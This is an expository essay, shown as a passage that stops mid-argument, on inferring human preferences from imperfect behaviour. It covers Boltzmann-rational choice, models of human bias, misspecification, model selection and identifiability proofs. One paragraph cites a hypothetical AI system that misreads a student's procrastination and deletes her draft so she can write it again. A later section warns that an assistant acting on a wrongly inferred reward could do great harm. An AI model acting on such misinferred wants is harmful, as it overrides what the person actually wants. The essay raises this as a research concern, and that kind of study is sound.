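# When adding structure to models of human error makes value inference worse

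## How preferences are inferred from imperfect behaviour

Value inference, also called reward inference, is the estimation of what a person wants from what that person does. Economists have practised it since the 1970s, often to predict how people would respond to a tax or price that nobody has tried. Computer scientists took it up around 2000 because many goals are hard to write down. A programmer can score a game of chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but has no such formula for scrambling an egg, and so tries to infer the goal from how skilled people do it. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is a model of route choice built on Google Maps data. Its developers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality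 by 16 to 24 per cent.

Because people make mistakes, an observer can't read their preferences directly from their behaviour. The observer has to assume something about how preferences lead to behaviour, including errors, and this assumption is called the human model. In a simple model, people mostly pick the better option and otherwise err at random. A more detailed model might include explicit terms for short-sightedness, false beliefs or limited attention. Since people do err in these ways, the detailed model often recovers their preferences more accurately, but sometimes it does worse.

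### Rewards, actions and Bayes' rule

Both traditions describe behaviour with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone making a series of choices under uncertainty. It has a set of states (for a driver, the position of the car and the traffic around it), a set of actions (turn, go straight on) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state and represents what the person wants. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the person can expect afterwards.

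In reinforcement learning, a program receives the reward function and works out by trial and error how to act. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way, from observed actions to the reward function behind them. The usual tool is Bayes' rule:

P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function)

The human model is the factor that gives the probability of each choice for each possible reward function, and the researcher has to supply it. The last factor, the prior, is how plausible each reward function was before anyone observed the person. Even with a human model, more than one reward function fits the same behaviour, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes.

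A useful model divides a person into a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour, including mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

The standard simple human model is the Boltzmann-rational one:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

When the rationality parameter β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they pick the best option more reliably. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this Boltzmann model the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, and its two-option form is used to train language models on human preferences.

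Suppose someone values soup for lunch at 2 points and a sandwich at 1. With β = 1, the two weights are exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(1) = 2.72, so she takes the soup 73 per cent of the time. With β = 3, they are exp(6) = 403 and exp(3) = 20, and she takes it 95 per cent of the time. For a given β, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the options' values, and a wider gap makes a mistake rarer.

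An observer can use the same formula to infer her preferences from her choices. Suppose the observer thinks she is equally likely to prefer soup by one point or the sandwich by one point, and then sees her choose soup once. If the observer assumes β = 3, the probability that she prefers soup rises from 50 to 95 per cent. If the observer assumes β = 1, it rises only to 73 per cent, and she has to choose soup three times in a row for it to reach 95. The assumed β therefore determines how strongly each choice counts as evidence. But a person with β = 1 and a gap of three points behaves exactly like a person with β = 3 and a gap of one. As Pitis points out, choices identify only the product of β and the size of the gap.

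Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann-rational formula by assuming that a person satisfices, meaning that on average her choice falls within some fixed distance of the best available. Among all the patterns of choice that meet this condition, the Boltzmann-rational one has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least beyond the condition itself. Economists, as Rawat and Rust recount, derive the same formula by assuming that people choose perfectly but that each option has some momentary appeal the observer cannot see. They therefore attribute to taste the variation that computer scientists attribute to error. Both readings give the same choice probabilities, so no amount of this kind of choice data can settle which is right.

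### Errors that lean one way

Boltzmann-rational errors scatter randomly around the best option, but many human errors lean consistently in one direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Nobody would conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it, but an observer who allows only for random error cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

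Two familiar biases could explain what the student did. One is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. If this bias was the cause, the student wanted to hand the paper in on time but had a false belief about how long it would take, and a helpful assistant would suggest starting sooner.

The other is hyperbolic discounting, in which people give disproportionate weight to rewards that are close at hand. A common version divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. Thirty days beforehand, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44, so the person would rather wait for the larger sum. A constant discount factor never produces this reversal. An observer who explains the student's behaviour this way might infer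 that the long nights of writing were what the student wanted, since someone governed by immediate reward went through with them. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that makes this inference and deletes the draft so that the student can have the joy of writing it again. Both explanations allow for bias and fit the same behaviour, but they attribute completely different wants to the student.

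More data does not help with errors of this sort. In the lunch example, suppose she prefers soup but picks up a sandwich on 75 days out of 100 because the sandwiches sit next to the till. With β = 1 and the same two hypotheses, the observer ends up with odds of e⁵⁰ to 1 that she prefers the sandwich, and another hundred such lunches would raise those odds further. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the point to the people whose judgements train language models. Neural networks can often learn well despite a good deal of random mislabelling, but a systematic bias among raters pushes the learned reward in one direction, and standard training does not correct it.

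### From one parameter to a learned planner

Filan (2020), introducing a podcast interview with Rohin Shah, describes three ways to infer people's goals from their behaviour. One is to assume that people pursue their goals optimally, which they do not. Another is to specify exactly how they fall short, which nobody knows. The third is to try to learn how they fall short at the same time as learning their goals. The Boltzmann-rational model is near the simple end of this range, with a single number to cover every kind of error.

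*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives a good example of a structured human model, which adds bias terms to the Boltzmann-rational formula. These terms represent possibly false beliefs about the world, the strength of discounting (k), and whether the person foresees her own future temptations. In the paper's test world, a walker takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe, but goes into a donut shop on the way. Random error explains this badly. A walker who discounts hyperbolically and does not foresee that she will would do this if she preferred the cafe overall, but not by too much. The program uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each combination of tastes, beliefs and biases. From three outings, two ending at the donut shop and one at the cafe, it inferred a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe.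 Without the discounting term, the same data made a preference for the donut shop more likely.

In the least structured approach, the researcher specifies no bias. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and outputs the probability of each move. In one version, they first fitted the network on tasks where they knew the reward, froze it, and then searched for the rewards that would reproduce the person's behaviour on other tasks. In another, they fitted the planner and rewards together, starting from a planner close to optimal. They needed the known rewards or the near-optimal start because behaviour alone cannot separate the planner from the reward when the planner is unrestricted. Their results were mixed, and they concluded that designers for now need a middle ground between learned planners and known human biases.

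### Why a better account of behaviour can give a worse account of wants

A model can predict behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values, as Evans and colleagues warned in 2015. Steinhardt and Evans developed this concern in a February 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noting that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had raised many similar points on his blog. They start from the fact that nobody observes a reward function, so the fitting procedure can only be corrected by comparing its predictions with people's actions. Enough data will usually make the inferred reward accurate too if the human model is correct, but not if it is misspecified. For example, if someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed infers that they like walking.

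In a companion post, *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt describes an analyst who infers people's tastes in drinks from their purchases but has no data on the weather, even though people want cold drinks on warm days. This omission distorts the fitted tastes. They may come to depend on other variables that correlate with temperature, or the estimated utilities may move closer together so that noise explains more of the choices. The model can still predict similar data well. Steinhardt therefore warns that a variable labelled "the utility function" may not represent people's actual utility.

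Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could in principle predict all of them, but a few small errors in how it represents the plan would bring it below 99 per cent. Anyone choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would then pick the one that is entirely wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans raise the objection that in real life the way someone studies reveals what the studying is for, so a correct account of the goal should predict the finer details better. They answer with a precedent from language modelling as it stood in 2017. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, but models built on trees predicted the next word less well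 than models that treated text as a flat sequence.

The last example goes beyond ordinary misspecification. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations, but it may still be false.

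For anyone thinking of adding bias terms to a human model, then, a better fit to behaviour is weak evidence of a better estimate of the reward. Added structure can do damage in four ways:

- Overfitting: with more parameters and the same limited data, the estimates start to follow chance features of the sample.
- Absorption: a bias term takes up behaviour that came from a real preference, as would happen if the walker above just liked donuts.
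- Lost identifiability: several combinations of reward and bias explain the behaviour equally well, so that even unlimited data of the same kind would not single one out.
- The wrong structure: the model corrects for an error the person does not make, like the observer who reads hyperbolic discounting into a student who misjudged the workload.

Steinhardt separates overfitting from misspecification because collecting more data fixes only overfitting. Overfitting occurs when data are scarce and noise drives the estimate, whereas a misspecified model can go wrong with any amount of data because its best fit changes from one situation to the next.

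### The case for modelling errors anyway

People err systematically, so a model that leaves this out is wrong even before it is fitted to data. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the true relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models, including the Boltzmann-rational one. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan argue more sharply that if the Boltzmann-rational model cannot account for what people do when their preferences are known, nobody should expect to use it to infer unknown preferences from behaviour. This is a persuasive criticism of the simple model, but a less persuasive reason to adopt whichever model predicts better, for the reasons Steinhardt and Evans give. Laidlaw and Dragan also left the test on reward learning to future work.

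*Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, shows how the simple model fails on a short-sighted person. In a small grid world, the person can see only a few steps ahead, so they walk to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further off. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice must conclude that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one. In their simulations, the harm from this kind of misreading was much larger than any differences in how informative the various biases were.

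The concern also applies to current practice with language models. Developers typically fit a reward model to raters' comparisons using one fixed β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that this treats every departure from the rater's true preference as uniform noise. They keep the formula and change only β, lowering it for comparisons where a second language model detects a likely cognitive bias, so that those comparisons count for less.

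Steinhardt and Evans themselves provide evidence on this side. They simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model of her behaviour allowed only for random error of unknown size, while the other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After Alice had put the task off for six days, the random-error model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about it. The model with discounting never assigned that a high probability, which was right because people often care a great deal about things they postpone.

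In an editor's note to Steinhardt's post, Shah argues that a hand-written model of human bias, though incomplete and inaccurate, will perform better than assuming an optimal human, and that its builders can improve it as they notice failures. This seems right when the alternative is a model that permits no error. But the usual alternative is a Boltzmann-rational model with β fitted to the data, which allows for error without specifying its source, and an incomplete bias model isn't guaranteed to do better than that. In Alice's case, when she finally did the work on the ninth day, the random-error model attributed the whole sequence to a high level of noise. Its estimate of how much she cared, which had been confidently wrong, returned to roughly where it had been before the first observation.

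## Statistical theory: when a simpler wrong model estimates better

A regression with two features is enough to show how leaving out a real bias can improve an estimate of what someone wants. Suppose an observer can measure how strongly a customer in a canteen leans towards each dish. This strength depends on the dish's freshness, which she values, and its nearness to the till, which sways her although she doesn't value it.

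choice strength = w × freshness + b × nearness + noise

The observer wants to know w, the weight she puts on freshness. The term with b is a bias term, and the noise has variance s². Both features have variance 1, and they have a correlation of ρ because the canteen puts its fresher dishes near the till. The observer has n measurements.

### The price of estimating a bias

Suppose first that the observer leaves nearness out and fits w by least squares. A dish one unit fresher than another is on average ρ units nearer to the till, so the estimate of w includes ρb from the till's pull. If the observer repeated the measurements many times on the same dishes, the estimates would average w + ρb, with a variance of s²/n.

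Including nearness removes the bias, but the two features are strongly correlated, and the regression can use only the part of freshness that nearness does not predict. That part has a variance of 1 − ρ², so the variance of the estimate rises to s²/(n(1 − ρ²)).

Statisticians usually measure total error by the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance:

without the bias term: ρ²b² + s²/n

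with the bias term: s²/(n(1 − ρ²))

Leaving the term out costs ρ²b² in squared bias. Putting it in costs an extra ρ²s²/(n(1 − ρ²)) in variance. The factor ρ² cancels, so for any correlation other than zero, omission gives the smaller error exactly when

b² < s²/(n(1 − ρ²))

The right-hand side is also the variance of the estimate of b in the full regression, so its square root is the standard error of b. An observer who cares only about w should therefore leave out a bias smaller than its standard error, even if the bias certainly exists.

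With s = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the mean squared errors of w are:

| Pull of the till (b) | Measurements (n) | Without the bias term | With the bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.213 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.0082 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.2026 | 0.0005 |

At 100 measurements, the standard error of b is 0.23. Ignoring a pull of 0.1 cuts the error in w to about a third, while ignoring a pull of 0.5 quadruples it. Modelling the weak pull in such a small sample is overfitting, because the noise in the estimate of b carries over into w. Modelling it starts to reduce the error at about 526 measurements. By 10,000 measurements, the variance has fallen a hundredfold, while the bias from ignoring the pull is unchanged.

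Claeskens and Hjort (2026), in *Focused Information Criteria*, derive the same threshold as a large-sample approximation for smooth statistical models in general. A simple model estimates better than one with an extra parameter as long as the parameter's true value lies within one standard error of the value that the simple model assumes. They call this threshold a tolerance radius.

As a compromise, the observer can include the bias term but start from a prior on which b has a typical size of 0.3 in either direction. This requires only a rough idea of how big such biases tend to be. With 100 measurements, Bayes' rule then applies about 63 per cent of the correction that the full regression would make. The mean squared error is 0.028 when the true pull is 0.1, a little over half the full regression's error, and 0.055 when the true pull is 0.5, almost no worse than the full regression's.

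### Correcting one bias out of two

People have more than one bias, which can damage estimates in a way that no amount of data repairs. Suppose fresher dishes also tend to have unfamiliar names, and an unfamiliar name puts the customer off food she would enjoy. Each unit of nearness adds 0.5 to her choice strength, and each unit of unfamiliarity subtracts 0.5. Nearness and unfamiliarity each have a correlation of 0.6 with freshness and are uncorrelated with each other.

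If the observer ignores both biases, the till raises the estimate of w by 0.3 and the names lower it by 0.3, so the errors cancel and the estimate is right on average. Now suppose the observer adds a term for nearness alone. The term is correct, since the till does influence her choices, but it removes only the upward error. The downward error grows from 0.3 to 0.3/(1 − 0.36), or 0.47, because the observer now estimates w from only the part of freshness that nearness does not predict. If her true w is 0.5, the estimate settles at 0.03, and the observer concludes that she hardly cares about freshness.

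| Human model | Error in w, n = 100 | Error in w, n = 10,000 | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 1.50 |
| Nearness only | 0.235 | 0.220 | 1.11 |
| Nearness and unfamiliarity | 0.036 | 0.0004 | 1.00 |

Removing one of two biases makes the estimate worse if they act in opposite directions with comparable strength. They don't have to cancel exactly, which would be a coincidence. An observer who knew about both could safely model both, though this would increase the variance of the estimate.

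Claeskens and Hjort's general result also covers this case. The threshold is the same whatever quantity the researcher wants to estimate when a model gains one parameter, but it depends on that quantity when the model gains two or more. The tolerance region then becomes an infinitely long strip, so some combinations of biases can grow large together without harming the estimate of w, though they would still harm an estimate of something else, such as how strongly the customer leans towards one particular dish.

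### What a wrong model converges to

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable, when the model is misspecified, so that no parameter value is right. As the amount of data grows, the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, but that limit may or may not be the quantity the researcher wants.

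A set of lecture notes, Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), sketches why. Write g for the true probabilities of behaviour and f for the model's. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood approaches the expected value of log f under g. That equals the expected value of log g, which no parameter can change, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from g to f:

D = expected value, under g, of log(g/f)

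The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Maximising the likelihood is therefore equivalent to minimising the divergence, so the estimate ends up at the member of the model family whose predictions are closest to real behaviour.

"Closest" here means closest in the predicted probabilities of behaviour. In the canteen, the closest regression without a bias term puts a weight of w + ρb on freshness, which is 0.45 too high when b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9. In another canteen, where the fresh dishes sit far from the till and ρ = −0.9, the same customer would appear to value freshness 0.45 less than she does. Each weight gives the best predictions possible without a bias term in its own canteen, but both differ from her true weight, w.

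White also showed that the standard significance tests fail under misspecification, and the Stanford notes give a corrected formula, the sandwich estimator, for the spread of the estimate. This formula describes how far the estimate is likely to fall from the limit, but an observer of human preferences needs to know how far the limit is from the truth.

O'Hagan's (2015) lecture slides, *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, give a numerical example of a machine that turns effort into work with a true efficiency of 0.65. Without friction, work would equal efficiency times effort. Friction wastes a growing share of the effort as effort increases, so the actual output is 0.65 × effort/(1 + 0.05 × effort). Even with infinite data, fitting the frictionless formula gives an efficiency of 0.605 when effort ranges from 0.1 to 2, and 0.529 when it ranges from 2 to 6.

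More data makes this analyst more confident, but the estimate stays wrong. The estimate from 11 observations at low effort was 0.549 with a standard deviation of 0.063, so the truth was within two standard deviations. The estimate from 91 observations at high effort was 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007, about 17 standard deviations from the truth.

Another example in the slides shows that there may be no range of data from which a simplified model estimates every parameter well. An object warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does, and the analyst fits a simplified curve to estimate the heating rate (truly 10) and the cooling rate (truly 0.413). Observations from the first moments gave a nearly correct heating rate of 10.57 but a cooling rate of 0.159. Observations over a longer period gave a nearly correct cooling rate of 0.401 but a heating rate of 12.77. An analyst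 who judged the model only by its cooling rate would therefore have preferred the longer period, where the estimated heating rate was less accurate.

### Letting the error take any shape

If the trouble is a wrong theory of error, one response is to stop theorising and let the data determine the shape of the error. Engineers do this with a discrepancy term, a flexible function that they add to a model to take up whatever the model gets wrong:

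observed work = efficiency × effort + discrepancy(effort) + noise

Statisticians usually model the discrepancy with a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth curves that favours no particular shape. Shah and colleagues' neural-network planner plays a similar role in value inference because it leaves the form of human error open.

*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) tests this on the simple machine. Without a discrepancy term, the analysis gave biased and overconfident estimates. Adding a flexible discrepancy term made predictions correct within the range of the data, but the analysis recovered the true efficiency only when the prior on the discrepancy was realistic. In O'Hagan's slides, a general-purpose prior made the estimate of efficiency much less certain, which is better than being confidently wrong, but the true value was still outside the range of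 likely values, and more data did not narrow that range.

For any value of the efficiency, some discrepancy curve makes the formula fit perfectly. The data therefore fix only the sum of the two terms, and the split between them depends on the prior. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) accordingly describes the standard discrepancy model, which Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced in 2001, as unidentifiable.

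Knowledge about friction corrected the estimate. O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort, to start out flat, and to slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. These conditions specify where losses begin and in which direction they go, but not how much work the machine loses. A model of human error could use similar knowledge, such as that people make almost no mistakes on trivially easy choices, or that temptation pulls towards the sooner reward and never away from it. This knowledge has to come from a source other than the behaviour under study.

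Whether the missing knowledge matters depends on what the model is for. Calibration researchers distinguish tuning parameters, which they adjust until the model fits, from physical parameters, whose true values they want to know. A weight on freshness can be a tuning parameter if the goal is only to predict behaviour in familiar conditions, but it is a physical parameter if the goal is to infer values or predict behaviour in new conditions. In O'Hagan's example, observations at efforts up to 4 did not help the flexible model predict output at an effort of 6.

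*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), a review, recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors left after fitting form a smooth pattern. The term is said to help prevent biased parameters, because they no longer have to compensate for the model's structural errors. Such a pattern is a sound test for misspecification, but the simple machine example suggests that the review is optimistic about how well the term prevents bias. The pattern shows that something is missing from the model, but not how much of the fitted behaviour to attribute to it.

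Pooling data from several individuals can reduce the uncertainty that a discrepancy term adds. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) fitted a deliberately simplified model to a number of simulated individuals. Without a discrepancy term, the model consistently underestimated both physical parameters. With a separate term for each individual, the estimates covered the true values, though some were very uncertain. Sharing information about the discrepancy across individuals cut the uncertainty by about a third for one parameter and almost half for the other. This gain depended on the individuals having very similar discrepancies. For human models, that would mean people who want different things but make much the same errors.

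### What model selection rewards

An analyst rarely knows how large a bias is, so must use the data to choose between models. Picking the model that best fits the data in hand doesn't work, because extra parameters always improve the fit. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, demonstrate this with simulated time series in which each value depends on the ten before it. They fitted models that used between one and 15 earlier values. The correct ten-value model forecast new data best when there were 2,000 or 3,000 observations, but a shorter and therefore wrong model forecast best when there were 100 or 500.

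The standard tools correct for this in different ways. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty for each parameter:

AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2 × number of parameters

The analyst picks the model with the lowest score. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 in the penalty with the logarithm of the number of observations, so the penalty grows as data accumulate. In cross-validation, the analyst fits each model to part of the data and scores its predictions of the rest, instead of using a formula.

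AIC, BIC and cross-validation all reward predictive accuracy. AIC approximates a model's expected loss on new data, as Ding and colleagues explain, and in large samples it agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation. BIC approximates the probability a model assigns to the whole dataset before being fitted to it. This is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each observation given the earlier ones, so BIC also scores predictions.

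*Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) recounts that BIC usually finds the true model given enough data, whereas AIC often doesn't but typically predicts better. Finding the true model sounds closer to what value inference needs. BIC's guarantee assumes that the true model is among the candidates, a condition *Are you sure?* (2026) also states. Value inference doesn't meet this condition, because nobody has a complete model of human error to include.

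In the canteen example with 100 measurements and a known noise level, AIC keeps the bias term when the estimate of b exceeds 1.41 standard errors, and BIC keeps it when the estimate exceeds 2.15. Because estimates vary from sample to sample, both criteria will sometimes lead to the wrong choice. BIC's stricter penalty makes it less likely to keep a harmful bias term but more likely to drop a useful one. When the true pull is 0.1, and the term does harm, AIC keeps it in about 20 per cent of samples and BIC in about 5 per cent. When the true pull is 0.5, and the term helps, AIC drops it in about 22 per cent of samples and BIC in about 49 per cent.

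At least with a single bias term, a model that predicts choices better also, on average, estimates the preference better. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) gives a condition under which a regression that leaves out real predictors predicts better than the true model. For one omitted predictor, this condition reduces to the inequality already derived for w. Omission helps when the data are noisy, the omitted effect is small, the predictors are highly correlated or the sample is small.

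With the second bias, model selection criteria no longer favour the model that estimates w better. In the example with unfamiliar names, adding the term for nearness cuts the unexplained variance from 1.50 to 1.11. With 100 measurements, this lowers −2 × log-likelihood by about 30 points, while the added penalty is only 2 for AIC and 4.6 for BIC. Both criteria would therefore strongly favour adding the term, and cross-validation would favour it too, even though the term makes a correct estimate of w badly wrong.

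Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation*, fitted 1.7 million regression models to simulated datasets of 100 observations each. Each model estimated the effect of one variable on an outcome. Some models included the right control variables. Others were biased because they left out a common cause of the variable and the outcome, or included a variable that both of them affect. Scholz and Bürkner then compared models with the same controls to see whether those that predicted better also recovered the effect better.

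For models with suitable controls, better prediction usually went with smaller error. This held in 95 to 99 per cent of datasets for one type of outcome and in 63 to 94 per cent for another. For models with the wrong controls, the ranges were 59 to 79 per cent and 51 to 93 per cent respectively. When the true effect was zero and the controls were wrong, models that predicted better were more likely to falsely indicate an effect, except where nearly all the models did so.

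This is good evidence that predictive accuracy can guide the choice of details once the causal structure is right. It does not cover the decision to add a bias term, because Scholz and Bürkner never compared models with different sets of predictors. They point to a known counterexample for that comparison. Suppose the canteen observer also recorded how much of each dish the customer finished, which depends both on how fresh it was and on how strongly she had wanted it. Adding this record to the regression would improve its predictions of choice strength but make its estimate of w worse.

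Some statisticians have tried to select models by how well they estimate the quantity of interest. In 2003 Claeskens and Hjort introduced the focused information criterion. *Focused median bias reduction* (2026) summarises it as choosing the model with the smallest approximate mean squared error for one parameter that the analyst names beforehand. For each candidate model, the analyst estimates the squared bias and the variance of that parameter's estimate and adds them. Squaring a noisy estimate of the bias gives too large a value on average, so the method subtracts a correction and replaces any negative result with zero.

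Claeskens and Hjort illustrate the difference with records of 691 people with diabetes, some of whom had developed serious eye disease. Five optional risk factors made 32 possible models. AIC selected the model with pulse rate and urine protein for every purpose. The focused criterion selected different models for different kinds of patient. For men with a high body-mass index and pulse rate but no urine protein or retinal swelling, it selected the model that added body-mass index alone. For otherwise similar men with retinal swelling, it selected the model that added a measure of blood sugar. For the two groups with urine protein, it selected the same model as AIC.

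For value inference, the obvious focus is the reward. The criterion would handle the two-bias canteen correctly if the analyst's largest model contained both biases, because it could then show that the model with no bias terms estimates w with the least error. But the criterion measures every candidate against the largest model. If that model contains only the nearness bias, its estimate of w, which is 0.47 too low, becomes the standard, and the accurate simple model looks biased by 0.47. With a single extra parameter, the focused criterion also makes essentially the same choice as AIC. It lets analysts select models for how well they estimate the quantity of interest, but analysts still depend just as much on having a correct model among the candidates.

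### Predictive and inferential likelihood

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, state the gap between the two goals as a theorem about human models. They offer it as a possible reason why, in their own experiment, a robot with the better-predicting human model inferred rewards less accurately. They define two scores for a group of people whose preferences the researcher knows:

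predictive likelihood = product over people of P(choice | true preference)

inferential likelihood = product over people of P(true preference | choice)

The human model directly supplies the probabilities in the predictive likelihood. The researcher computes the inferential likelihood by applying Bayes' rule to the model and a prior. Claim 5.1 is that a model can score higher on the predictive likelihood and lower on the inferential likelihood.

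The proof is a small example in abstract symbols, which translates easily into lunches. Nine people visit the canteen. Three prefer soup, and of these two take soup and one takes a salad. Six prefer sandwiches, and of these four take a sandwich and two take a salad. The observer's prior gives each preference a probability of one half. Two human models are available:

| | Soup | Salad | Sandwich |
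|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, soup lover | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Accurate model, sandwich lover | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Skewed model, soup lover | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Skewed model, sandwich lover | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The accurate model matches the observed frequencies exactly, and its predictive likelihood is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³. The skewed model overestimates how often sandwich lovers take salad, and its predictive likelihood is (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, a quarter as large.

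In the inference, soup and sandwiches give the preference away under either model, so only the three salads count. Under the accurate model, both groups are equally likely to take salad. A salad then leaves the observer at one half, and the inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Under the skewed model, a salad points to a sandwich lover with probability 2/3. That is right for two of the salads and wrong for one, so the inferential likelihood is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or 0.148. The model that predicts worse infers better. (The proof as printed has an exponent of 3 in this last expression. That is a slip: it would give 8/81, or 0.099, and reverse the claim, but only two sandwich lovers took salad.)

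The example works because the prior is wrong. Twice as many of these people prefer sandwiches, so a salad comes from a sandwich lover two times out of three. The skewed model produces that figure by exaggerating the sandwich lovers' taste for salad, an error that offsets the error in the prior. If the observer starts instead from the true proportions of one third and two thirds, the accurate model scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and the skewed model 16/125 (0.128), so the reversal disappears.

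It would be a mistake to conclude that a correct prior is enough to keep the two scores in line. Bayes' rule connects them as follows:

log inferential likelihood = log predictive likelihood + log prior probability of the true preferences − log probability of the choices averaged over all preferences

The prior term is the same for every human model, so inference becomes more accurate only to the extent that a model makes people's behaviour more probable under their true preferences than under the alternatives. If a change to the model makes behaviour more probable by the same factor under every preference, it raises the predictive likelihood and the term the formula subtracts equally, and the two increases cancel out.

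Suppose the canteen has eight seats and the customer takes her usual one 90 per cent of the time. A model that includes this habit but treats her choice of dish as a coin toss assigns a probability of 0.45 to her taking her usual seat and choosing her favourite dish. A model that treats the seat as random but correctly predicts that she chooses her favourite dish three times in four assigns the same outcome a probability of 0.09. The seat model predicts her behaviour far better, but it can never be used to infer anything about what she likes to eat, however accurate the prior.

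Milli and Dragan suggest fitting human models directly for inferential likelihood, and note that the sum over all possible rewards makes this harder to compute. Fitting this way also requires people whose preferences the researcher already knows, as in a known-reward task. Without them, the only model-dependent term an observer can calculate is the probability of the choices averaged over possible rewards, which the formula subtracts.

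## Proofs about what behaviour can reveal

More data fixes overfitting, but some mistakes in value inference would remain even if the observer could predict everything a person will ever do. How much an observer can learn about rewards from behaviour depends on what the observer already knows about the planner. This section starts with an observer who knows nothing about the planner, then adds knowledge step by step.

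### When the planner could be anything

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows a person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. The observer can learn nothing more by watching her, but must still split the policy into a reward function and a planner, which can be any rule for turning a reward function into a policy. A pair fits if the planner, given that reward function, returns exactly her policy.

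Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is short: take the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the person's policy. Suppose a woman always picks dessert over fruit. At least three strange pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, account for this and for everything else she does:

| Planner | Reward function | What follows about her |
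|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake |
| Indifferent: returns her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to her |

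An assistant that acted on the wrong pair could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, doesn't change the order of a person's preferences. An observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. Ambiguity about the planner can remain even after observations in many environments, because a planner may err differently in each one.

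Bayes' rule uses the probability of her behaviour under a given reward function. This probability is an average over all possible planners, weighted by how plausible each planner was before her behaviour was observed. It cannot be calculated without those weights, and her behaviour cannot supply them.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Theorists usually escape results of this kind by giving simpler explanations a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument runs as follows:

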